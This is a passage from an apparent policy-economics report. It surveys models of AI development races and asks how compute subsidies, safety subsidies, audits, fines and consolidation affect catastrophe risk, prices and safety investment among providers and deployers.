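A general fall in chip prices may also lower costs for people who attack AI systems. Howe and colleagues found that when attackers and defenders both doubled their compute, attacks succeeded more often at every model size studied, although the attackers' advantage shrank as models grew. Governments can avoid this problem by providing compute support that only developers can use.

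*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 blog post by an alignment researcher, argues that the field still needs ways to "productively scale up compute" into making AI models honest, easier to monitor and better at following their users' intent. Without them, a safety team given twice the compute could not make full use of it, whereas the race model assumes that it always can.

Actual compute use gives a rough check on the model. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute. Safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In the invented race with a trade-off of 1, developers would choose a share that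 small only if each had about 39-to-1 odds of avoiding a disaster. A company that sees more danger than that may still devote only 6 percent to safety if it believes extra compute would add little safety, or if it lacks something else that safety work needs. In either case, cheaper compute would do less for safety than the model predicts.

### Later models of the race

Later models support the idea that competition causes much of the danger. Gan models three developers over several years, in an illustrative scenario where racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If the prize no longer depends on who arrives first, the developers slow down enough to cut the chance to 12 percent. A common speed limit chosen to maximise their joint payoff would lower it to 6 percent.

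Gan also finds that developers offset part of any safety gain by racing harder. If each month of safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent at an unchanged speed, but it falls only to 66 percent because developers speed up. Requiring them to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5 percent lowers the risk to 53.6 percent, though they also raise the share going to capability research from 50 to 75 percent. Jensen's posts report the same kind of response in the one-period model, where more productive safety work leads developers to raise both safety and performance.

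In Gan's model, safety depends on time as well as compute, which makes cheap compute look less useful. Half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and quadrupling safety compute makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. These figures are assumed, not measured, but if they are roughly right, a developer can't make up for too short a schedule by buying more compute.

It also matters where the extra safety compute comes from. The developers in Jensen's model have only two uses for compute, while real developers also use it to serve customers. In a companion paper, Gan finds that moving compute from serving customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent without delaying any new capability. Cheaper compute gives a developer no particular reason to make that shift.

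In other models, developers can watch each other and stop. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a firm keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in its profit is larger than the added risk of disaster. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If firms find out slowly enough, they may never stop, in which case disaster is certain. Finding out faster can also make things worse for a while, because it lets a firm wait for its rival to stop first. Jensen's model can't represent any of this, so it may overstate the danger between developers that can observe and trust each other.

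A related paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety improves over time. If the risk of disaster rises in proportion to the gap between capability and safety, racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms do. Support that speeds up safety work may therefore not end the race.

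None of these models includes the price of compute, so their results neither support nor contradict the condition τ > α/γ. In Tsoy's model of ordinary errors, safety work never makes the product less useful, and competition leads firms to invest more in safety, whereas in Jensen's model it leads developers to cut corners. Cheaper compute is therefore more likely to help with everyday errors that cost a developer money than with a disaster whose risk the developer shares with its rivals.

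In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen concludes that changing the price of compute alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and that discounts for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better.

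## How the number of developers changes the effect of support

Jensen and colleagues held the number of developers fixed while they changed the price of compute. A model that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016 as *Racing to the Precipice* shows why the number matters. Each of n teams draws a capability at random between 0 and 1, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its level of safety is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Suppose each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the strongest team sets its safety equal to its lead over the runner-up, the most it can choose and still win. That lead averages 1/(n + 1), so the winner avoids a disaster one time in three with two teams and one time in six with five. If no team knew any capability,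 including its own, each would choose a safety level of 1/n, and the winner would avoid a disaster one time in two with two teams and one time in five with five. Danger therefore grows as teams are added and as they learn more about who is ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* notes that cutting safety to win can still be rational for every team.

### When more money makes a race safer

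*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous.

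Giving every firm more resources also brings AGI sooner, but its effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, firms expect to gain from AGI, and extra resources make it safer. Above that number, firms expect to lose from AGI but race anyway, and extra resources make it more dangerous. Dziuda explained in an account by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that firms would still race because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win.

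A simple hypothetical race shows how such a cutoff can arise. Each of n identical firms puts a share u of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of finishing in any year is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, and if it finishes first, its system causes a disaster with probability u. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if its system is safe, but every firm loses D if the system causes a disaster. Let E be the present value of the race to one firm.

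A firm that finishes first gets 1 − (1 + D)u on average, but finishing ends the race, so it gives up E. A little more speed therefore gains it 1 − (1 + D)u − E. The extra speed also makes its own system more dangerous, which costs it (1 + D)u. The firm does best where the gain equals the cost:

1 − 2(1 + D)u = E

A firm that expects more from the race thus spends less on speed. If everyone's resources double, AGI comes sooner, so whatever the firms expect from it counts for more today. When E is positive it rises, and the firms shift towards safety. When E is negative it falls further, and they hurry. Nothing changes when E is zero, which happens when a firm's chance of a safe win exactly balances its expected loss from a disaster, or (1 − u)/n = uD. Combining the two equations gives the critical number of firms:

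n = 2 + 1/D

If a firm would lose as much in a disaster as the prize is worth, the critical number is three. The table uses a loss of that size, a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and an industry that would need 20 months on average if it spent everything on speed.

| Firms sharing the same total | Disaster risk | Risk if each firm has twice as much | Risk if each has ten times as much | Average wait for AGI (years) | Wait if each has twice as much |
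|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 13.7% | 7.6% | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 22.7% | 21.9% | 20.6% | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 27.4% | 28.1% | 29.1% | 6.1 | 3.0 |

A firm's budget has little effect on the risk unless the firm has no rivals. Reducing the number of firms from three to two improves safety more than doubling the budgets of the remaining two does.

Doubling both kinds of spending leaves u unchanged, so this race is exactly on the line τ = α/γ from the previous section, where cheaper compute has no technical effect on risk. The changes in the table therefore come entirely from the firms' incentives. A regulator would have to add these to the technical effect of cheaper compute, which could be in the opposite direction. It would also need to know how much the firms would lose in a disaster. If that loss were a third of the prize, the critical number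 would be five instead of three.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation, regulating resources and commitment devices for firms can each raise welfare in some environments. Limiting compute can backfire when there are few firms, because they might have spent some of the extra compute on safety. In the UChicago Harris account, Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capability.

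### A cautious public developer

A government can also enter the race itself. According to UChicago Harris, a public project that put safety before speed would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. Switzerland is advancing a similar model, according to the same source.

The size of the benefit depends on whether the public developer joins the existing firms or replaces one of them. Suppose a public developer has the same budget as one of the three firms in the table but spends only a tenth of it on speed, and private firms get nothing if it wins. If it joins as a fourth developer, the risk falls from 25 to about 23 percent because it sometimes wins. The private firms become very slightly less careful, since they have one more competitor that could beat them. If the government instead takes over one of the three firms and runs it this way, the remaining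 two become more careful and the risk falls to about 21 percent.

Sharing the public firm's results would also help. When a public firm joins three private ones, the private firms slow down if each expects a safe public success to give it benefits worth more than a ninth of the prize, for instance through cheap licences.

All of this holds only if the government stays cautious. A public developer that raced to beat a foreign power would be a fourth ordinary competitor and raise the risk to about 26 percent.

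### How much the prize adds to the speed

Gan distinguishes two reasons why labs go too fast. Each lab ignores the danger it poses to the others, and each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. The model covers the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three racing labs get through this period in 18 months. Under the joint speed limit from the previous section, which caps the share of compute used for capability research, they take 69 months.

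Consider one lab deciding whether to arrive a month later. The delay costs it 0.25 percent of its expected payoff through discounting and 2.5 percent through a lower chance of winning the prize. The lab counts only a third of the hazard that the delay removes. It therefore waits only if the delay cuts the industry's cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) by three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule no lab falls behind another, so a cut of 0.25 percent is enough. For n labs, the cut that a racing lab demands is

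nδ + k(n − 1)m

where δ is the monthly discount rate, k measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and m is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. More labs raise this hurdle.

| | Hazard cut needed to accept a month's delay | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
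| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum) | 15 | 81% |

The 18 months, the 75 percent chance of catastrophe and the number of labs are inputs to the model. All three come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the first two are its judgments. Gan also assumes that compute doubles every six months, that labs discount the future at 3 percent a year, that the prize makes up half of what they have at stake, and that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research. Gan sets k to the value that makes them choose that half. The 69 months is a result of the model, but it depends on these assumptions and leaves out customers' gains, so it is not an estimate of the best speed for society.

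The share of the danger that comes from the contest is less certain than the table suggests. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is done first, but only 39 percent if it is done after making each lab count all the hazard from its own research. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, those figures fall to 69 and 20 percent. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of k produces the assumed race.

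These incentives explain why raising safety's share of compute to 25 percent at every lab lowers the risk only to 53.6 percent, as the previous section reported. By Gan's formulas, the risk would fall to about 46 percent if the labs kept their research share unchanged. But government funding for the extra safety work would not change the reward for arriving first, and a month's delay would prevent less harm than before, so the labs put more compute into research and leave none for customers. Under a common rule, the same safety share gives a risk of 4.1 percent.

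Support could lower the reward for speed by raising what a lab gets if it loses. Each lab in Gan's model has a stake that it keeps, win or lose, unless there is a catastrophe. Tripling this secure stake would cut the prize's share of the total from a half to a quarter and lower the racing risk to 48.7 percent. Tripling the prize instead would raise its share to three quarters and the risk to 81 percent. A large government contract reserved for the winner would therefore make the race more dangerous, while a guaranteed contract for every lab would make it less dangerous. However, guarantees also attract newcomers, and with the secure stake tripled, a fourth lab would raise the hurdle from 4.5 to 5.5 percent.

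### Whether rivals respond to restraint

A government might support just one lab that promised to go slowly. In the UChicago Harris account, rivals respond to a convincing commitment by slowing down too. Gan finds a weaker response. If only one of three labs adopts the pace a common rule would set, the others cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute, and the risk falls to 57 percent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of the reduction from binding all three labs.

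When one of n labs becomes slightly more careful, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than n(n − 2) times a lab's secure stake. That threshold is 3 times the stake for three labs, 8 times for four and 15 times for five. Below it, rivals speed up, so paying one lab to be slightly more careful is more likely to backfire when there are more labs.

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a race in which holding back does not reduce a player's risk. Suppose the first of two players to deploy AGI wins a prize worth 10, and there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. A player that deploys first expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. A player that lets its rival go first expects −20. Deploying is better by 8, although both players would prefer that nobody deployed. If each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe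 instead, the figures would be −192 and −200. The difference would still be 8 because each player faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whoever deploys.

Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. The region can be closed either by making a deployer liable for both players' losses, which are twice what one player would suffer, or by giving the loser enough of the prize. Support that increases the winner's prize would work against both remedies, because it widens the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs that drives the race.

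The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can see each other's progress and slow down, and a higher risk does restrain them. The effective hazard is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as unattractive as the rising risk the firms actually face. If an advance raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety improves at half the firms' top speed, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace when the effective hazard is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and keeping pace with safety are both equilibria. Above 1, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. Support that increased the profit from advancing would raise both cutoffs, and faster progress in safety would lower them.

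Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can develop a model for a long time before anyone outside sees it can build a lead that its rival discovers too late. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing lasts only if the delay between development and deployment is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten that delay, which gives a government a reason to make such access a condition of support.

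*Racing to Ruin* shows how much danger rivalry can add. If each of two firms can see immediately when the other stops, the technology advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had made no progress, and at most as far as a firm would take it if it thought its rival was about to stop. In one example, better technology lowers costs and the firms compete on quantity, which puts these limits at 0.51 and 0.59 units of progress. At the example's level of risk, the chance of disaster is 23 percent at the lower limit and 25 percent at the upper, so competition for customers adds very little danger. In another example, firms compete for shares of a prize, and the corresponding chances are about 44 and 78 percent, so rivalry can add much more.

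In the quantity example, a per-unit subsidy makes the firms stop earlier. The price starts at 5 when sales are zero, and unit cost starts at 1. A subsidy of 1 per unit has the same effect on profits as raising the starting price to 6. It lowers the later stopping point from 0.59 to 0.41 and the chance of disaster from 25 to 18 percent, because firms with larger profits gain proportionally less from another cut in costs and have more to lose. This result requires the subsidy to be the same whatever technology the firm uses. A subsidy that paid more for more capable systems could have the opposite effect.

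Fudenberg and Koh extend the result about the later stopping point to any number of firms that observe one another. But the result holds only if every firm is willing to stop. If each firm is independently willing with a probability of 90 percent, the chance that all of them are willing is 81 percent with two firms and 59 percent with five.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how people behave in such races. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a participant one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the participant's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Races lasted at least five rounds, after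 which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that a higher maximum risk would make participants safer and that participants' attitudes to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction, and unsafe choices were about as common when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. In the fullest version of a further analysis, which covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 percent higher when the opponent had just made one. After a round in which both had played safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

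The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. The effect was barely statistically significant, and it lost significance when the analysis excluded participants' first choices. Among participants who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Every race also had two participants who each bore their own risk, so the experiment could not test larger races or a shared catastrophe. The evidence that participants responded to their opponent's last move is stronger, and it is consistent with the models in which one developer's restraint can spread.

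### Fewer developers or a smaller prize

Customers are worse off when the government supports fewer developers. In the invented market without accidents, two developers sell 40 million units a month and welfare is 1.6 billion dollars. A single developer would sell 30 million at 70 dollars a unit, reducing welfare to 1.35 billion. The subsidy needed to bring the price down to cost would double, from 30 to 60 dollars a unit.

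In the invented race, going from two firms to one lowers the risk of disaster by 6 percentage points. If the single developer kept its market power for ten years, society would lose $30 billion from sales that never happened. Consolidation would then be worthwhile if a disaster cost more than $500 billion. The catastrophes feared from AGI would cost far more than that, so high prices alone are a weak argument against having fewer developers. They are a better argument when the danger is ordinary accidents, especially since Tsoy found that competition can lead firms to spend more on preventing those.

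A more serious objection is that fewer developers means fewer independent checks. In the invented race, each firm knows exactly how dangerous its system is, but real developers can miss faults that a rival would find. A government can also use one developer's results to judge another's claims. If each developer had an independent 40 percent chance of noticing a fault common to all their systems, at least one would notice it 64 percent of the time with two developers and 92 percent of the time with five.

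Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, add that too few firms may enter the market, as well as firms moving too fast. A firm may hold back to learn from its rivals' experiments, and a policy that discouraged entry would make this worse. They also find that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as developers' technologies grow more alike. Similar technologies also weaken the argument for independent checks, because five labs that train similar models in similar ways will tend to miss the same faults.

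Consolidation also makes a government dependent on the developers it has chosen. A government with only one supplier could hardly carry out a threat to withdraw support, and the supplier would know this. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, critics of slowing AI development already warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

Most of the danger in these models comes from the reward for beating rivals, which a government can reduce without reducing the number of developers. Gan distinguishes a shared limit on research speed from an agreement on prices or output. Labs could in principle accept such a limit and still compete for customers, provided competition authorities accept the distinction.

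Labs could also publish all their capability findings immediately. Each lab's research would then advance every lab equally, so none could get ahead. In Gan's model, this slows the labs to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use the rest. Publication could also help people who want to misuse AI, a danger the model doesn't include.

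A government could offer cheap compute only to developers that accept a speed limit, or only to those that publish. Either condition would preserve price competition and independent checks, but the leading developers, whose speed matters most, can most easily afford to refuse the subsidy.

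## Subsidies passed from model providers to the firms that deploy AI

The developers in the earlier sections sold directly to their customers, but many AI products reach customers through a second company. A provider trains a general model and charges for access. Deployers adapt the model to a particular trade and sell the result. Harvey and Thomson Reuters, for example, both sell legal assistants built on OpenAI's models. A government can subsidise the provider, the deployers or the customers, but the companies can then change their prices, so the recipient may not keep the benefit.

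### How a subsidy travels along the chain

In the invented market without harm, each unit cost 40 dollars. Suppose that 30 of those dollars are a provider's cost of running its model and 10 are the deployer's own costs. The provider charges deployers f dollars per unit for access, and two deployers then compete by choosing how much to sell, each selling (90 − f)/3 million units. The provider earns f − 30 dollars on every unit, and its total profit is highest when f = 60. Customers then buy 20 million units at 80 dollars each, compared with 40 million at 60 dollars when the two developers sold directly. Alvarez-Blaser, Cavallo and colleagues describe how, when firms at both levels have market power, their mark-ups compound, which raises prices and reduces sales.

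If the government pays 30 dollars per unit, the outcome is the same whoever receives it.

| Who receives the 30 dollars | Access fee | Deployers' price | Customer's net price | Sales (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| The provider | 45 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| The deployers | 75 | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| The customers | 75 | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Customers gain only 10 dollars of the 30-dollar subsidy. If the deployers receive the subsidy, the provider raises its fee by 15 dollars, and the deployers pass on two thirds of the remaining 15 dollars to customers. Lowering the price to cost would take a subsidy of 120 dollars a unit, four times as much as when the developers sold directly.

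Competition between providers would pass more of a subsidy on to customers. If it held the fee at the provider's cost of 30 dollars, customers would receive two thirds of any subsidy. They would receive only one third if the government subsidised just one of the two deployers, because the unsubsidised deployer would sell less. RBB Economics likewise reports, in a review for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, that the share of a cost change that a business passes on depends on whether its whole industry faces the change, on demand and supply conditions, and on competition at each stage of the supply chain.

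### Compute subsidies and product quality

Cheaper compute affects the quality of a product as well as its price, because deployers use compute to adapt the model. Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, study one provider and two deployers. The provider first sets two prices: a, for each unit of data a deployer uses to adapt the model, and f, for each unit of use afterwards. The deployers then choose how much data to use, see each other's quality, and set their product prices.

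Deployer i uses V_i units of data, which raise its quality g_i above the quality of the original model by the same number. Its sales are

d_i = 1 + g_i − p_i − u(p_i − p_j) + v(g_i − g_j)

where u and v measure how readily customers switch to a rival with a lower price or a better product. Its profit is

(p_i − f)d_i − aV_i − c_V V_i²

The last term is the cost of preparing the data, which can be large. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions. The provider earns fd_i + aV_i from each deployer and spends c_F V_i² on compute. The government repays a share of that spending.

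Qian and colleagues prove that the subsidy always benefits customers. But they call it cost-effective only if customers gain more than the government spends, which is possible only when c_F + 2c_V is below a threshold. The data preparation cost, c_V, counts double because the provider has to lower its price for adaptation to persuade a deployer to prepare one more unit of data, and it then earns less on every unit.

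The table shows the effect of the subsidy in an invented case with a base quality of 99, u = 2, v = 0.5 and c_V = 0.25, which make the threshold about 1.7. Compute is cheap when c_F = 0.5, so c_F + 2c_V = 1, and expensive when c_F = 2, so c_F + 2c_V = 2.5. The figures are rounded changes in millions of dollars.

| | Cheap compute, 20% repaid | Cheap compute, 50% repaid | Expensive compute, 20% repaid |
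|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | +775 | +3,139 | +167 |
| Government | −692 | −3,673 | −225 |
| **Customers and government** | **+83** | **−534** | **−58** |
| Provider | +572 | +2,085 | +181 |
| Both deployers | +67 | +392 | −16 |
| **Everyone** | **+722** | **+1,943** | **+108** |

A 20 percent subsidy costs the government about 70 million dollars for each dollar by which quality rises, whether compute is cheap or expensive. But more customers benefit when compute is cheap, because products are already better and sell more. An extra dollar of quality is then worth 76 million dollars to customers, compared with only 52 million when compute is expensive.

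When compute is cheap, the best subsidy rate is about 20 percent. Above roughly a third, the subsidy costs more than customers gain, because deployers use so much more data that the government's bill grows faster than the benefit.

Falling compute costs can therefore make a subsidy worthwhile, as happens in the example once c_F drops below about 1.2. But no fall in compute costs will be enough if data preparation is so expensive that it keeps the sum above the threshold. Parts of the paper's policy discussion contradict its own propositions by recommending subsidies where data are costly to prepare.

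The provider always gains from the subsidy, but deployers can lose when compute is expensive. In that case, the provider charges them less to adapt its model but more to use it. Deployers also spend more on data to keep up with each other, and the higher usage price and extra data spending together outweigh what they save on adaptation.

The cost-effectiveness test is stricter than the definition of welfare used so far because it ignores profits. The combined gain is positive in all three cases (last row of the table), including the two that fail the test. Even if raising each dollar wastes another 20 cents, the subsidy for expensive compute still produces a net gain of about 63 million dollars. A government that counts the provider's profit would therefore subsidise far more often than one that counts only customers' gains, and the difference matters most when the provider is foreign.

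Neither test measures safety, because the model has data making a product more useful but includes no accidents or third parties. With cheap compute and a 20 percent subsidy, sales rise by 9 percent, so total harm would also rise by 9 percent if the extra data did nothing to prevent it. Harm to third parties of a little over 7 dollars per unit would cancel the 83 million dollar gain.

### Who pays for safety in the chain

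Tsoy models accidents, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, but not catastrophes. Deployers lose reputation and pay penalties when accidents happen, and both they and the provider can reduce these losses by training the model on safety data. The provider's data protect every deployer's customers, while a deployer's data protect only its own customers but suit its product better.

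In a simple version, accidents cost a deployer H/x dollars on each unit it sells, with safety

x = k + √n

where k is the deployer's own safety data and n is the provider's. (The model comes with one unit of safety data, so n is at least 1.) The deployer pays t dollars per unit of data. Let A be the profit it gains when its cost per unit falls by a dollar. It buys data until AH/x² = t, which gives

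x = √(AH/t)

For m deployers whose products have similarity e, A per unit sold is

2(2 + e(m − 2)) / ((2 − e)(2 + e(m − 1)))

Suppose five deployers each sell 10 million units and e is 0.75. The formula then gives 1.36 dollars per unit sold, so A is 13.6 million dollars. But if all five cut their costs by a dollar, their joint profit would rise by only 0.40 dollars per unit, because most of what one deployer gains from lower costs comes from the others. Competing deployers therefore spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. The combined gain to deployers and customers would be 1.20 dollars per unit, so in this case deployers also spend slightly more than is best for the two groups together.

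If H is $1 and safety data costs everyone $850,000 a unit, each deployer aims for x = 4, and accidents cost it 25 cents per unit sold.

The provider doesn't pay for accidents in the basic model, but it can charge more for a safer one. It invests first and then negotiates a fee with each deployer, keeping a share μ of what the deal is worth. As long as the deployers also buy safety data, the provider's data are worth what they save the deployers. With flat fees and a cost of t_P per unit of data, it chooses

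√n = μmt/(2t_P)

When the provider keeps 60 percent of the gain (μ = 0.6), √n is 1.5, compared with 2.5 if it kept the whole gain. The provider under-invests because it pays for the data before it negotiates, and the deployers then keep 40 percent of the benefit. Charging by use lowers √n further, to about 1.1, because usage fees raise the deployers' costs per unit and leave less to share.

In this example, each deployer makes up for the provider's under-investment and still reaches x = 4, so the products are no less safe. This wastes about 850,000 dollars, because five deployers pay separately for protection that the provider could have supplied once. Under-investment by the provider makes the products less safe only when the deployers buy no safety data of their own.

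### Subsidies, audits and fines

A government can repay part of the deployers' safety costs or part of the provider's. It can also require a minimum level of safety and check it with audits, or fine deployers for accidents. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to the example and gives changes in millions of dollars. The minimum standard requires x = 5, and the fines raise deployers' accident costs by 56 percent, just enough to have the same effect on safety.

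| Policy | Safety, x | Provider | Five deployers | Customers | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay 36% of deployers' safety costs | 4 to 5 | +2.9 | −1.1 | +2.0 | −6.1 |
| Repay 40% of the provider's safety costs | 4 | +0.9 | +1.7 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Minimum standard for deployed products | 4 to 5 | −0.5 | −2.7 | +2.0 | 0 |
| Fines for accidents | 4 to 5 | −5.1 | −0.4 | −2.5 | +5.6 |

Subsidizing the deployers makes their products safer but leaves the deployers worse off. Each deployer's costs fall, but so do its rivals', and the provider negotiates higher fees. The provider also stops buying safety data, because deployers can now get their own cheaply. Tsoy concludes that subsidies raise profits. Joint profit rises here by about $1.8 million, but the provider gains more than that and the deployers lose money.

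If the government repays the provider 40 percent, the share of the gain that it loses in bargaining, the provider chooses the efficient √n of 2.5. This rule has the same form as σ = 1 − φ. The deployers then buy less safety data, so x stays at 4 and the subsidy only reduces duplicated work. Safety rises only if the government repays the provider more than 62.5 percent, the rate at which the deployers stop buying data. Repaying 80 percent would raise x to about 4.9 and cost 15.9 million dollars, while repaying the deployers instead would raise x to 5 for 6.1 million.

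Audits and fines spare the government the expense of subsidies but reduce profits. Tsoy warns that this could slow the adoption of AI, and that very strict rules could drive the provider out of the market. Although the deployers pay the fines, most of the cost falls on the provider, because AI becomes less valuable to the deployers and they negotiate lower fees. Tsoy's results assume perfect enforcement, which favours the minimum standard. The model doesn't reproduce an earlier finding by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari that a weak safety standard can backfire.

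Tsoy shows that if the government transfers part of the deployers' existing liability to the provider, the provider recovers the expense through higher fees, and investment and profits stay the same. This result assumes that the two sides also negotiate over the deployer's safety data. Adding new liability usually increases safety investment, unless most accidents are ones that more training can't prevent.

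If no outsiders were harmed, none of the three policies that raise x to 5 would be worthwhile, because the deployers already spend more than enough to protect their own profits. But if the deployers bear only a quarter of the harm (φ = 1/4), outsiders suffer 3/x dollars of harm per unit. Raising x from 4 to 5 then saves outsiders 7.5 million dollars, which is more than any of these policies costs everyone else. The best level of x would be about 7. To reach it, the government would repay 68 percent of the deployers' safety costs, rather than the 75 percent that 1 − φ implies, because competition already raises x.

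These calculations assume, as Tsoy's model does, that the deployers are alike and that AI changes their costs too little for any of them to drive the others out. The number of providers may matter less, because in an extension of the model where switching is costly, competition between providers lowers fees but doesn't change how much anyone invests in safety. If deployers use a freely available AI model, there may be no provider whose safety data protect all of them, and safety is generally lower.

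### When a subsidy changes how open a model is

Providers also decide how much to disclose. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* treats openness as anything that makes a model easier to adapt, such as documentation, tools or downloadable weights (the numbers that a model learns in training). In the first of two periods, an established provider chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness, and a deployer adapts the provider's model. In the second, a rival provider arrives and the deployer can switch.

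Openness helps the provider now, because the deployer uses the model more. But it also helps the rival later, because the deployer can reuse some of the published tools and knowledge. What holds the deployer back is the experience it has gained with the first model. It stays if

kQ ≥ η

where Q is its use of the model in the first period, k is how much it learns from each unit of use, and η is openness. The provider therefore has three sensible strategies. It can charge the high fee, open the model completely and let the deployer go. It can keep the deployer with a high fee and little openness, or with a low fee and more openness, since a low fee encourages the use that builds experience.

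Now the government pays the deployer s for each unit of use. In the paper's illustration, the deployer earns 5 per unit, the provider's fee is either 0.8 or 2.5, and s is 0.5. If k is 0.185, the subsidy has this effect:

| | No subsidy | Subsidy of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fee in the first period | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Fee after the subsidy | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Openness (maximum 1.5) | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Use in the first period | 3.4 | 2.1 |
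| Use in the second period | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Welfare before government spending | 77.6 | 69.1 |

The subsidy makes the high fee more attractive to the provider, which would collect it on more use. The provider raises its fee by more than three times the subsidy and makes its model harder to adapt. Its profit rises from 9.6 to 11.7, while the deployer and the final users lose. The government also spends 5.1.

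The effect can also be positive. If k is 0.06, the same subsidy leads the provider to stop trying to keep the deployer and to raise openness from 0.08 to the maximum. Total use over the two periods rises from 7.0 to 18.4, and both providers, the deployer and the users gain.

With these numbers, the harmful switch happens only when k is between about 0.180 and 0.187, and the helpful one only when k is between about 0.050 and 0.066. Outside those ranges, the provider keeps its strategy and the subsidy increases use. The jump is abrupt partly because the provider can choose only two fees. The example shows that a usage subsidy can backfire, but not that it usually will.

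The paper suggests studying conditions on both the fee and the openness of any subsidised model, because a provider that faces only one condition can adjust the other. It does not consider safety, which matters most in the favourable case. A provider can't fully take back weights it has published, so a temporary subsidy could cause a permanent release. A government would have to weigh the gains from easier adaptation against any misuse the release made possible.

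### What the three models measure

| | What the government subsidises | Order of moves after the subsidy | What counts as welfare | Effect of the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | The provider's compute for adapting models | Provider sets prices; deployers choose data, then product prices | Consumer surplus minus the subsidy | Customers gain more than it costs only if compute and data are cheap and the rate is moderate |
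| Tsoy | Safety data bought by deployers or the provider | Provider invests; fees are negotiated; deployers invest, then sell | Profits and consumer surplus, with uncompensated harm added in an extension | Paying deployers raises safety; paying the provider does so only if deployers buy no safety data |
| *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* | Each unit of model use | Provider sets fee and openness; deployer adapts; a rival arrives and the deployer chooses again | Profits and consumer surplus, before government spending | Can raise or lower openness and use |

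Only Tsoy's subsidy pays for safety directly. The compute subsidies that several Chinese cities offer are closer to the one Qian and colleagues study.

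## Paying for safety: rewards, penalties and standards

Tsoy's subsidy repays part of what firms spend on safety data, regardless of what the data achieve. A government can instead give a developer money or compute only if its system is safe enough. This can be much cheaper, but someone has to define "safe enough", measure whether each system meets that standard and withhold support from developers whose systems don't.

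### The terms of a contract

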